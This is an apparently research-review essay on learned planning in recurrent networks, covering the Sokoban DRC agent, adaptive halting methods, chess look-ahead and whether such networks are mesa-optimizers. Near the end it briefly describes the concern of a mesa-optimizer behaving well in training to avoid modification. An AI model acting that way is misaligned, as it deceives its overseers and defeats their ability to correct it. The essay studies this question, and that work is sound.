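Their most direct test used a level with a target at the entrance to a corridor and a box next to it. Another box and target were at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target would block the entrance and make the level unsolvable. With a corridor of 2 squares, the agent solved at least half of the levels without thinking steps. It needed one thinking step to do so with 6 squares, two with 10 and three with 14. (The text gives the second length as 4, apparently a misprint, since the corridors measured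 2, 6, 10 and 14.)

Four more squares therefore require about one more thinking step, as expected if a route grew backward from the far end at a steady speed. Any process that passes information from square to square could produce this pattern, whether or not it compares plans. But the test shows that something far away can change what the agent does with the box beside it, once the information has had time to arrive.

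Taufeeque and colleagues concluded instead, with low confidence, that the DRC does not perform explicit search. They saw the network sometimes replace one plan with another, but found no plans represented side by side and no mechanism for choosing between them.

As part of their evidence, the researchers looked for the value of each plan. Probes that read the whole board recovered the network's estimate of future reward almost perfectly. Probes at individual squares did less well, and the researchers could not find separate values for different plans. They suspect the whole-board probes were indirectly counting the squares the agent would step on, a number that nearly determines the remaining reward.

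They also compared the DRC with A\*, a standard search program that repeatedly extends the partial solution with the lowest estimated total length. If the DRC searched in a similar way, it should have needed more thinking steps on levels where A\* examined more positions, but the relationship was weak. This is poor evidence against search in general, because A\* examines positions one after another and the DRC extends many routes at once. A level with hundreds of short dead ends could take A\* a long time but the DRC only a few ticks.

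The later study found some of what the earlier one had missed. Two routes can be active together, and the network uses inhibition to select between them. The table compares the mechanism with each part of the definitions.

| Requirement | What the network has | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A sequence of future actions | Routes in the path channels | Yes |
| A plan that researchers can read | Channels that predict moves up to 50 steps ahead | Yes |
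| A plan that affects behavior | Changes in action after edits to the channels | Yes |
| Several candidate plans | Competing partial routes for a box | Yes |
| Evaluation of predicted outcomes | Negative signals from dead ends, and stronger signals on some routes | Partly |
| Selection of the plan with the highest value | Inhibition that keeps the strongest route | Only if strength counts as value |

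The remaining disagreement is about the last two rows. A defender of the search account can argue that a route's strength is its value, because the strength rises when the route connects to a target, falls when the route is blocked, and determines which route wins. Real search programs also use rough estimates. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* takes this view, and its claim that the network is a mesa-optimizer depends on it.

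However, strength can be a bad guide to the outcome. In the experiment with routes of 7 and 13 squares, the longer route incurred at least 0.6 points more in step penalties, but the network chose it because of the direction of its last squares. Bush and colleagues also removed walls in the middle of a game to open a shorter route. The plan switched to the new route in three of their five published examples, whereas a program that compared the lengths of both routes would have switched in all five. The researchers suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching. Inhibition would have this effect, since an established route suppresses new ones before they can grow.

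Search is a reasonable name for what the network does with a single box. It generates partial routes, abandons those that fail and selects one that connects the box to a target, though not reliably the best one. There is much less evidence that it compares complete solutions to a level, where the order of the boxes often determines whether the level can be solved. The researchers cannot yet explain what makes the network leave one box and move another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes its choice of plan.

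## When the ability appears in training, and what a price on computation does to it

Nothing in the DRC's training directly rewards it for using extra computation well. Researchers have used copies of the network saved at different stages of training to find out when it learns to do so anyway.

### The first 70 million steps

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint, a copy of the network's weights, every million steps for the first 50 million steps of a 250-million-step training run. For each checkpoint, they measured how well probes could read the plan from the network's last layer and how many more of 1,000 medium levels the network solved when given five thinking steps. Checkpoints whose plans were easier to read tended to gain more from the thinking steps, with a strong correlation between the two measures.

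A correlation within one training run is weak evidence of causation by itself, because almost everything about a network improves early in training. But Bush and colleagues also found that thinking steps began to help the network solve levels at about the same time as they began to improve its plans. Since editing the plan changes the agent's moves, better plans probably account for much of the gain. A direct test would be to stop the plan from changing during the thinking steps and see whether the gain disappears.

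Taufeeque and colleagues tracked the benefit for longer, measuring it as the solve rate with eight thinking steps minus the solve rate with none. Most of the benefit appeared within the first 70 million training steps, and it grew slightly until 200 million. It then stayed roughly constant on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones.

### Why the benefit declines on medium levels

Amortization could explain the decline. With more training, the network may store in its weights some of the work it used to do during the extra ticks. It would then form a good plan for a medium level in the first few ticks and gain less from extra ones. Hard levels often need longer plans, so extra ticks would still help with those.

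Taufeeque and colleagues speculate instead that the network learns better heuristics for when to think on medium levels. An agent that already paces when it needs time would gain little from being given thinking steps at the start. If so, the network may need as much computation as before but has become better at getting it without help.

The benefit could also decline because of how it is measured. Suppose thinking steps raise the solve rate from 60% to 66% early in training and from 80% to 84% later. The benefit falls from six points to four, but the share of failures that the steps prevent rises from 15% to 20%. The benefit is also a net figure, because thinking steps make the network fail some levels it would otherwise solve. If these losses became more common, the benefit would shrink even if just as many levels needed the extra steps.

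Researchers could use checkpoints to distinguish between these explanations, though more than one may be right. If the cause is amortization, later checkpoints should have more accurate plans after the first three ticks and need fewer ticks before the first push. If the agent has become better at timing its thinking, it should pace more on levels that earlier checkpoints solved only with thinking steps. Counting newly solved and newly failed levels separately would show whether extra time had become more harmful.

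### Three pressures toward speed

A speed prior is a preference for the faster procedures among those that fit the training data. It could affect whether a network learns to pursue a goal by search, because searching takes more computation at run time than recalling a stored answer.

Training can favor speed in at least three ways:

- **A fixed iteration limit** rules out procedures that take too long but doesn't distinguish between the rest. With a limit of 30, finishing after 5 iterations is no better than finishing after 25, but a procedure that needs 35 fails.
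- **A penalty on iterations** makes every additional iteration count against the network. At 0.01 per iteration, those three procedures would cost 0.05, 0.25 and 0.35.
- **A cost on acting late** applies to time in the task rather than to computation. The DRC pays 0.1 for each move, but the three ticks it runs before the move are free.

### Adaptive computation time

*Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) introduced a method, ACT, for training a network to choose its own number of iterations. After each iteration, an extra unit produces a halting value between 0 and 1. The network stops when the sum of these values reaches 0.99.

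Its answer is a weighted average of the answers from all the iterations. Each iteration's weight is its halting value, except that the last one receives the remainder *R*, which brings the total to exactly 1. For a single input, the training loss is

prediction error + τ(*N* + *R*)

where *N* is the number of iterations and τ is the price of computation. If the halting values are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the network stops after three iterations. The remainder is 1 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the penalty is 3.5τ.

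Training reduces *R* by raising the earlier halting values, because *N* is a whole number and can't be reduced gradually. If the first value rises from 0.2 to 0.7, the sum reaches 1 after two iterations, *R* is 0.3, and the penalty falls to 2.3τ.

A more obvious penalty, on the average stopping time, treats each halting value as a probability of stopping. Graves found that networks trained this way learned to keep the average low while still running many iterations. For example, a network could assign a 98% probability to stopping at iteration 1 and 2% to iteration 10. The average stopping time would be only 1.18, although the network ran ten iterations. The final output would have little weight in the average of the outputs, but the networks learned to offset this by making the numbers in their final outputs much larger.

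Graves argues that some penalty on computation is necessary because a network would otherwise tend to run for as long as possible. The penalty's effect varied between tasks. When asked for the parity of up to 64 bits, presented all at once, networks without ACT got almost 40% of the answers wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. ACT networks averaged less than 5% errors when the penalty, τ, was 0.03 or lower, and lower penalties led to faster learning and better accuracy. On addition, however, ACT networks succeeded at every penalty tested, and those with higher penalties needed fewer training examples.

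A higher penalty on computation may also change what the network learns. Graves speculates that it leads a parity network to handle larger chunks of the input in each iteration and then combine the results. Going through 64 bits one at a time takes 64 iterations, while chunks of eight need only eight, plus any needed to combine them. But the block must then learn the parity of all 256 eight-bit patterns during training, so the penalty would in effect shift part of the work from inference to training.

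### PonderNet

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, changed both the stopping rule and the penalty. After iteration *n*, their network gives a probability λₙ of stopping there if it has not already stopped. The overall probability of stopping at iteration *n* is therefore

*p*ₙ = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λₙ₋₁)λₙ

If the first three values of λ are 0.2, 0.5 and 1, the network stops after one iteration 20% of the time, after two 40% of the time, and after three 40% of the time.

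Training calculates the error of the answer at each iteration and averages these errors using the stopping probabilities. ACT averages the answers first and scores the result, so its individual answers don't have to be correct. PonderNet's full loss is

Σ *p*ₙ × errorₙ + β × KL(*p* ‖ *g*)

The KL divergence measures how far the network's stopping probabilities *p* are from a reference distribution *g*, and β sets how much this difference matters. The reference has the same chance of stopping at every iteration. If that chance is 0.2, it stops after one iteration 20% of the time, after two 16% of the time, and after five on average.

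This term discourages stopping much earlier than the reference as well as much later, so it does not simply penalize each extra iteration. Banino and colleagues argue that minimizing the number of iterations is not necessarily a good objective by itself, and that training should also encourage the network to try different stopping times. In their parity experiments, the networks followed the reference fairly loosely. When the reference averaged ten iterations, they learned to use about three, and they failed only when it averaged about one.

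Banino and colleagues then tested extrapolation with 96-position vectors, training on those with 1 to 48 nonzero entries and testing on those with 49 to 96. PonderNet was almost perfectly accurate, while ACT did no better than guessing. PonderNet averaged about three iterations on the ordinary parity test and five on this one.

The vector stayed the same size, so this test required the network to process more bits but not to accept a larger input. The network handled at least 49 bits in five iterations, or about ten or more per iteration. Its procedure therefore seems closer to processing bits in chunks, as Graves described, than to flipping a single digit at every 1.

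It is unclear how much of ACT's failure came from its penalty on iterations. ACT also combines answers differently and uses an approximate gradient, and it was unreliable even on problems like those in training. The result also may not generalize. *Adaptive recurrent vision performs zero-shot computation scaling to unseen difficulty levels* (2023) describes convolutional networks that were trained with an ACT penalty and, as the title states, adjust their computation to difficulty levels absent from training.

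### A run-time penalty on prefix sums and mazes

After a reviewer suggested a comparison with progressive loss, Bansal and colleagues tried a different penalty that scored the network's answers over successive iterations and gave later errors more weight. They did not publish the weights. If these were 1, 2, 3 and so on, and every wrong answer counted as one error, a network that was wrong for only the first five iterations would have a loss of 15, and one that was wrong for only the first ten would have a loss of 55. The network runs for the same number of iterations in both cases, but reaching the answer earlier lowers its loss.

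The table compares the results with those of recall networks trained without the penalty.

| Training | 512-bit strings | 59×59 mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Run-time penalty | 72.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary loss | 96.2% | 82.7% |
| Progressive loss | 97.1% | 97.3% |

The penalized maze networks are the ones mentioned earlier that solved 93.8% of 33×33 mazes. They probably had recall, although Bansal and colleagues do not say whether they did. Without it, even the best networks solved only 11% of the 512-bit strings and 86% of the much smaller 13×13 mazes.

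The penalty may have favored a fast procedure that works only up to a certain size. A 9×9 maze needs few iterations, so a slower procedure that would also work at 59×59 has no advantage in training to offset its penalty. Alternatively, the networks may have learned a suitable procedure that became unstable over long runs. Running them for hundreds of extra iterations on 33×33 mazes would help distinguish these explanations. If their accuracy fell, instability would be the more likely cause.

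The experiment also changed more than the pressure to answer quickly, because scoring many iterations requires the network to produce usable answers throughout the run. That requirement could itself change what the network learns. A fairer comparison would score the same iterations with equal weights, then vary how steeply the weights rise. Bansal and colleagues call their experiments preliminary and recommend a more thorough study.

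Rewarding early answers does not always hurt these networks. Progressive loss also does this, because it often scores an answer before the 30th iteration (after about 23 iterations on average, given the sampling rule). Yet it improved accuracy on large mazes and roughly halved the number of iterations needed for 512-bit strings. Unlike the run-time penalty, it starts from partly finished states, which trains the network to keep making progress late in a run.

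### When pacing is worth its cost

In Sokoban, pacing survives training even though each step costs 0.1 points. Six paced steps cost 0.6. If the only benefit is a better chance of earning the 10-point completion bonus, pacing pays when

10 × increase in the chance of solving > 0.6

so it must raise that chance by more than six percentage points. The earlier threshold of three percentage points was lower because it also counted the other benefits of solving the level.

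Discounting raises the threshold again, since a 10-point bonus is worth only about 8.3 points if it arrives six steps later. Ignoring all other rewards, if the agent had a 50% chance of earning the bonus immediately, pacing would have to raise that chance to about 67% to be worthwhile. If the chance were already 78% or more, even certain success after pacing would not make up for the delay. The exact figures depend on when the agent would finish and what else it would earn, but pacing is clearly worthwhile only when the agent is fairly likely to fail without it.

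Six thinking steps on medium levels give a gain of 4.7 percentage points, which is below the six-point threshold, so the completion bonus alone would not justify pacing for six steps on every medium level. Pacing could still be worthwhile on the levels where the extra time prevents a mistake. When Taufeeque and colleagues added a do-nothing action with a smaller penalty, the agent used it in place of some of its cycle steps, but the total time it spent waiting or cycling stayed about the same. By the same reasoning, that total should have risen, because waiting was penalized less.

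The trade-off between delay and success may also explain why a time penalty did less damage in Sokoban than in mazes. On some Sokoban training levels, a hasty push leads to failure, so the agent can gain more reward by waiting than it loses to the penalty. The maze networks trained only on small mazes, where they had little to gain from a slower procedure. If this is right, adding a few large mazes to the training set should make the run-time penalty less harmful. The DRC also runs ticks before every move without a penalty, whereas the maze penalty directly discouraged long computation.

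### Learned stopping in looped transformers

*RecurTrace* (2026) added the ACT and PonderNet stopping methods to a looped language model and kept the model's other weights fixed. It tried three penalty strengths for each method, and in all six cases the model learned to stop after one iteration. Few examples benefited from more iterations, so the pressure to stop early outweighed the gains on those examples. *RecurTrace* attributes this collapse to adding the penalties after training and does not treat it as evidence against training the whole network with them.

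Other stopping methods depend more directly on whether another iteration helps. Ouro's developers first trained its stopping gate together with the model, then refined the gate based on how much one more iteration reduced the error. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) notes that this gate gave the best results on MMLU at every computation budget in Ouro's tests. But a simple rule based on how much the internal state had changed came within one or two points, so most of the benefit was possible without a learned gate.

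Learned stopping can also make the underlying model worse. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) reports that models trained with a unit that decides when to stop did worse than models of the same size trained without one, when both ran for the same number of iterations. The models had 140 million to 1.3 billion weights. A low average iteration count therefore does not by itself show that learned stopping saves computation, because a model trained without it might reach the same accuracy in fewer iterations.

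The stopping method can affect what a model learns because it also determines which iterations are scored during training, as *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) points out. Hsun-Yu Kuo and colleagues studied this effect without penalizing iterations in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*. They trained small looped transformers on inputs shorter than 20 symbols and tested them on lengths from 20 to 60. One group trained with as many iterations as the input had symbols. For a second group, that number varied randomly by up to five in either direction. A third group learned which numbers of iterations to use and was rewarded for lower prediction error.

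The table shows the average accuracy on longer inputs. An input counts as solved if the network's answer was correct after at least one of the iterations tested. The figures in brackets are standard deviations across training runs, in percentage points.

| Task | Matched to length | Randomly varied | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 22.1% (9.9) | 30.9% (5.9) | 45.0% (2.7) |
| Nested structure (Dyck-1) | 66.6% (33.3) | 88.2% (18.7) | 97.5% (3.6) |
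| Listing distinct symbols | 78.5% (17.5) | 73.2% (9.3) | 82.8% (3.3) |
| Copying | 68.7% (13.2) | 55.9% (8.5) | 43.2% (2.7) |

Varying the number of iterations made training runs more consistent on every task, and learning the number made them more consistent still. Kuo and colleagues suggest this is because training at several nearby depths favors weight changes that help at all of them. Such changes need not lead to a procedure that works on longer inputs. On copying, the learned schedule had the least variation between runs but also the lowest accuracy, so training consistently produced a procedure that extrapolated poorly.

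## Whether these networks pursue an internal goal by search

A network can make good use of extra computation without having a goal of its own. To describe networks that do have one, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside it. Later work on chess and Sokoban networks refers to this definition.

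Training is an optimizer in this sense, because it searches through possible weights for ones that reduce the loss. The network it produces might also be an optimizer, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer. They call the training process the base optimizer. The base objective is the loss or reward that the programmers chose. The mesa-objective is whatever the network uses to score its own options, and the programmers don't specify it directly.

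The definition depends on a system's internal process rather than its results. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. A person searched for a good design earlier, when the cap was being designed.

A mesa-optimizer could competently pursue the wrong objective. In one example, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. An agent that aims for red things would earn just as much reward in training. If the doors later turn blue and other objects are red, that agent would navigate skillfully to the wrong objects.

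### When training should favor search

Training can tune a network's responses in advance, or it can build a network that works out a response to each new problem by search. Perfect play at tic-tac-toe follows simple rules, so search adds nothing. Hubinger and colleagues expect search to become worthwhile as problems become more varied, and they illustrate this with a toy model.

Suppose there are *N* kinds of problem, each requiring completely different behavior. Training has a total of *P* bits of optimization to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the set of remaining options. Building a network that applies *x* bits of its own to each problem uses up *f*(*x*) of the total, and training spreads the rest evenly over all *N* kinds. Each problem then receives

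(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

For example, let *P* be 1,000, and suppose a search procedure uses up 600 of that and provides 20 bits for each kind of problem, leaving 400 for tuning. With 10 kinds of problem, tuning alone provides 100 bits for each, while search with the remaining tuning provides 40 + 20 = 60. With 100 kinds, tuning alone provides 10 and the combination provides 4 + 20 = 24. The combination provides more than tuning alone once there are more than 30 kinds.

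Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. The most doubtful assumption here is that every problem needs different behavior. The maze networks were trained on many mazes, but a single simple rule solves all of them, so variety alone did little to favor search.

Another reason to expect search is that it can store complex behavior compactly. The list of turns through one long maze may be longer than a general procedure for solving mazes, so training that favors short descriptions might produce a general maze solver even from a single maze. The table applies this and other conditions from the paper to these networks.

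| Condition | Expected effect on learned search | Maze networks | DRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied problems | More likely | Many mazes, one rule for all | Levels with different layouts |
| Shared weights | More likely | Yes | Yes |
| Memory | More likely | Between iterations | Between ticks and moves |
| Built-in search | Less likely | None | None |
| Penalty on computation | Less likely | None in standard training | None on ticks, 0.1 points per move |

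Memory matters because it lets a network continue a computation after producing an output, as the DRC does when it keeps improving its plan while it walks.

Gradient descent also has to reach a search procedure through small improvements, which is difficult if the procedure is useless until most of its parts are in place. Sokoban may make this easier, because a kernel that extends a route by one square already helps when a box is close to its target. The mechanism could therefore have developed gradually.

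A penalty on running time should shift computation into training and make mesa-optimizers less likely. But Hubinger and colleagues warn that it could also make the objectives of any mesa-optimizers that do arise match the reward less closely, since a proxy takes less time to compute. They compare this with evolution, which gave people an aversion to pain. A child avoids stubbing a toe because it hurts, without calculating how the injury would affect its chances of having children twenty years later.

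### From extra iterations to an internal goal

The argument that a network of this kind pursues its own goal has four premises:

1. Extra iterations improve the network's answers.
2. The improvement comes from search.
3. An objective represented inside the network guides the search.
4. That objective can differ from the training reward.

A network is a mesa-optimizer if it runs a search guided by an internal objective. A network that does better with more iterations may be searching, but the improvement alone doesn't prove it. The question matters for safety because the internal objective may differ from the reward.

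The maze networks clearly benefit from extra iterations, but the argument stops at search. DT-Net's answers match dead-end filling, which never compares two routes.

*a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* calls its network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two ends of a maze, but considers the network's range of goals too narrow for studying more capable mesa-optimizers. Even that label seems too generous under the 2019 definition, because the two ends are part of the input and nothing in dead-end filling scores possible routes between them. Training selected the rule because it produces a route, much as a designer selects the shape of a bottle cap because it keeps liquid in.

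The mistakes on mazes with loops also show that a network can appear to pursue the wrong goal without having a goal at all. In the training mazes, the squares left after filling dead ends are the same as the shortest route, just as the doors are the same as the red objects in the example above. DT-Net behaves as if it learned to find the remaining squares rather than the shortest route, but a fixed rule for filling dead ends is enough to explain this.

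The Sokoban agent comes closer to pursuing an internal goal by search. It solves more levels when given extra thinking steps, but it could do this without search if it used the time to compute more complicated features of the board, as a deeper feed-forward network might. The competing routes inside the network make this unlikely to be the whole explanation, and search is a reasonable description of what it does for a single box. It is harder to tell whether an objective guides that search.

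### The case that the Sokoban agent is a mesa-optimizer

In *Interpreting learned search*, another version of *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) claim that the DRC settles whether mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist. They compare its path activations with a Q function, which estimates the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state. A strong activation in a "box right" channel similarly favors pushing a box right from that square.

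These activations also reflect targets and obstacles farther along a route, and when routes conflict, the network usually chooses the strongest. Other channels can add to or subtract from a route's strength, which lets the network apply rules of thumb to the choice.

The DRC therefore has counterparts to the main parts of a planning program, though its designers built in none of them. It has a partial model of where pushes lead, a number it uses to favor some routes over others, and a process that selects between them.

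The number also differs from the reward. The agent loses 0.1 points with every step, but Taufeeque and colleagues report that the path activations do not capture a plan's length. A separate output estimates the remaining reward, probably by counting the active squares in the path channels. The network thus computes one quantity that reflects the step penalty and uses another to choose its routes, which is the best evidence that it has an objective distinct from the reward.

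In their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues are a little more cautious. They call the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer" but credit it with only "sort of a value function". They also define a mesa-optimizer more loosely, as an AI that optimizes a goal and is itself the product of an optimizer. This definition omits the requirement the DRC has most trouble meeting, that the system represent its objective explicitly.

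### Objections to the claim

The network prefers short routes because it usually chooses the first route to connect. Taufeeque and colleagues agree with this account. When they gave the longer of two routes a head start, the network chose that route.

A race can still be a form of search. Breadth-first search examines every square one step away, then every square two steps away, and so on until it reaches the target. It finds a shortest route without comparing the lengths of complete routes. So the race is weak evidence against search, but it does limit what the objective can be, because a network that scored routes by length should not have changed its choice when the long route got a head start.

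It is also possible that activations spreading from square to square don't evaluate anything. Water poured into pipes spreads locally, stops at blocked ends and comes out of an open one without comparing routes. But some planning methods also work locally. Value iteration, for example, repeatedly computes the value of each position from the values of its neighbors. If reaching a target is worth 10 points and each step subtracts 0.1, the positions one, two and three steps away get values of 9.9, 9.8 and 9.7.

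Those values are predictions of reward, whereas the DRC's activations have no known conversion into points. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge several such differences. The value of a plan in the DRC results from an equilibrium between many activations, rather than being a number stored in one place. The selection mechanism has built-in biases, such as favoring "down" over "right" when two routes are equally good. The network also considers each box separately instead of representing the whole state of the game.

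The researchers' reply depends partly on how search is defined. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues say a neural network can use heuristics and partial models and still be searching, as long as it explicitly represents competing plans and selects among them. The DRC does this for the routes of a single box. Whether it also meets Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 definition of an optimizer depends on whether route strength counts as a score, and they acknowledge that no general and precise definition exists.

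A more serious objection is that the network may have no separate representation of its goal. In every level, its weights respond to a target's color and start a route there. The network clearly represents where the targets are, since most of the eight channels that record object positions hold target locations. But the goal of reaching them may exist only in the weights that connect these channels to the routes. A planning program usually has a separate test for success, which a programmer could change from "boxes on targets" to "boxes in corners" without changing the search. The known mechanism of the DRC has no such test.

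In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to read which target would receive a box next. It had an F1 score of 54.3%, and editing the network with it produced the intended change in 4.6% of cases on average and 13.2% on a more lenient measure. Edits to box directions worked far more often, which suggests that the network does not choose its moves using a stored choice of target. However, the researchers later found that their probes had also picked up channels that were merely correlated with the plan, so the edits may have missed the important ones.

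A better test would be to write a false target into the target channels at an empty square and see whether a route extends toward it. The edit would have to be strong or repeated, because the network receives the real board again on every tick. If the agent pushed a box there, that would show at least that its search depends on a stored goal location, but not that the network could search for a different kind of outcome.

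The mismatch with the reward may also be too harmless to matter, and Taufeeque and colleagues themselves call it benign. Because short routes usually win the race, the agent's behavior stays close to what the reward encourages. It is debatable whether this is a different goal or the same one divided between two parts of the network.

The race lets the network avoid counting steps, which resembles what Hubinger and colleagues describe as precomputing a proxy. This supports the premise that an internal objective can differ from the reward, but not the stronger concern that an agent will skillfully pursue something its designers didn't want.

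Researchers could test that concern with a Sokoban version of the red doors. They could train an agent on levels where every target lies beside a wall of a particular color, then test it on levels where the targets lie elsewhere. If the agent planned long routes to squares beside the colored walls and ignored the real targets, that would be much stronger evidence of a misaligned goal than a missing step penalty is.

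### Look-ahead in a network without a loop

A network can look ahead without benefiting from extra iterations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. The full program searches a tree of moves, but they used the network alone. It has 15 layers and 109 million weights, with no repeated block, and it gives a probability for every move after a single pass. Even so, it reaches a rating above 2,600 on Lichess.

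The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. A network that looks ahead should use information about h4, where the third move lands, when it chooses the first move.

To test this, the researchers changed a small detail of each position, ran the network on the result, and copied the internal values at one square into a run on the original position. Copying the tenth-layer values at the landing square of the third move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the changed square and the landing squares of the first and third moves, the largest effect of any square in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

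They also found a connection in the twelfth layer that often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting this single connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

These results apply to difficult positions that the network solved, so they don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary play. The selection also favored sacrifices. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83% of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the reply landed elsewhere.

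Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a network trained to play chess well without built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Leela gives this some support, but this version was trained to imitate the results of an earlier model's tree searches, so its training data already reflected the benefits of looking ahead. The DRC learned from rewards alone, so it is the better example of planning that arose without a planner to imitate.

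Search also requires comparing several lines of play, not just looking ahead along one. Jenner and colleagues examined a single line and did not test whether the network compares it with others. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later reported evidence that Leela's network considers alternative sequences and processes information up to seven moves ahead, though this depended heavily on the position. Neither result identifies an objective that the network uses to choose between lines.

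Finding look-ahead search inside a network is not enough to show that the search controls its behavior. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on "forgotten" puzzles, where the network ends up not choosing the right move, to see whether look-ahead fails or something else overrides it. According to its subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead.

The maze networks show that a network can benefit from more iterations by repeating a simple rule, without searching, and Leela shows that a network with a fixed number of layers can examine future moves. Researchers therefore can't determine whether a larger model uses search by checking whether it has a loop or improves when given more time.

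### What small networks can show about larger ones

The DRC has about 1.3 million weights, roughly a hundredth as many as GPT-2 small, an early language model. It shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce a process with several parts of search without anyone building them in, but not how often this happens or whether it becomes more common in larger systems. Taufeeque and colleagues say that whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal is unresolved, and Jenner and colleagues warn against drawing immediate conclusions about language models from results in chess.

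A goal is also unusually easy to look for in Sokoban, because researchers know the exact reward and can see the boxes, targets and moves on the board. A language model acts by producing text, and if it has goals, researchers may not know what to look for or which part of its behavior would reveal them.

The DRC has almost no bearing on the scenario that concerns Hubinger and colleagues most, in which a mesa-optimizer behaves well during training to avoid modification. The system would need an objective that extends beyond the next change to its weights, and it would have to model the training process and expect the threat of modification to end. The DRC's input is a picture of a small warehouse, which contains no information about training.

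Small networks are more useful for testing methods. The probes that Taufeeque and colleagues used in 2024 missed the competing routes that the later study found in the same network's channels. If probes can miss this much in a network with 96 channels, failing to find an objective in a much larger model is weak evidence that none exists.

Even reliable evidence that a large model does not search would not fully settle whether it is safe. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search makes a coherent objective likely, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. A model built from learned rules could consistently push toward a bad outcome without being a mesa-optimizer.
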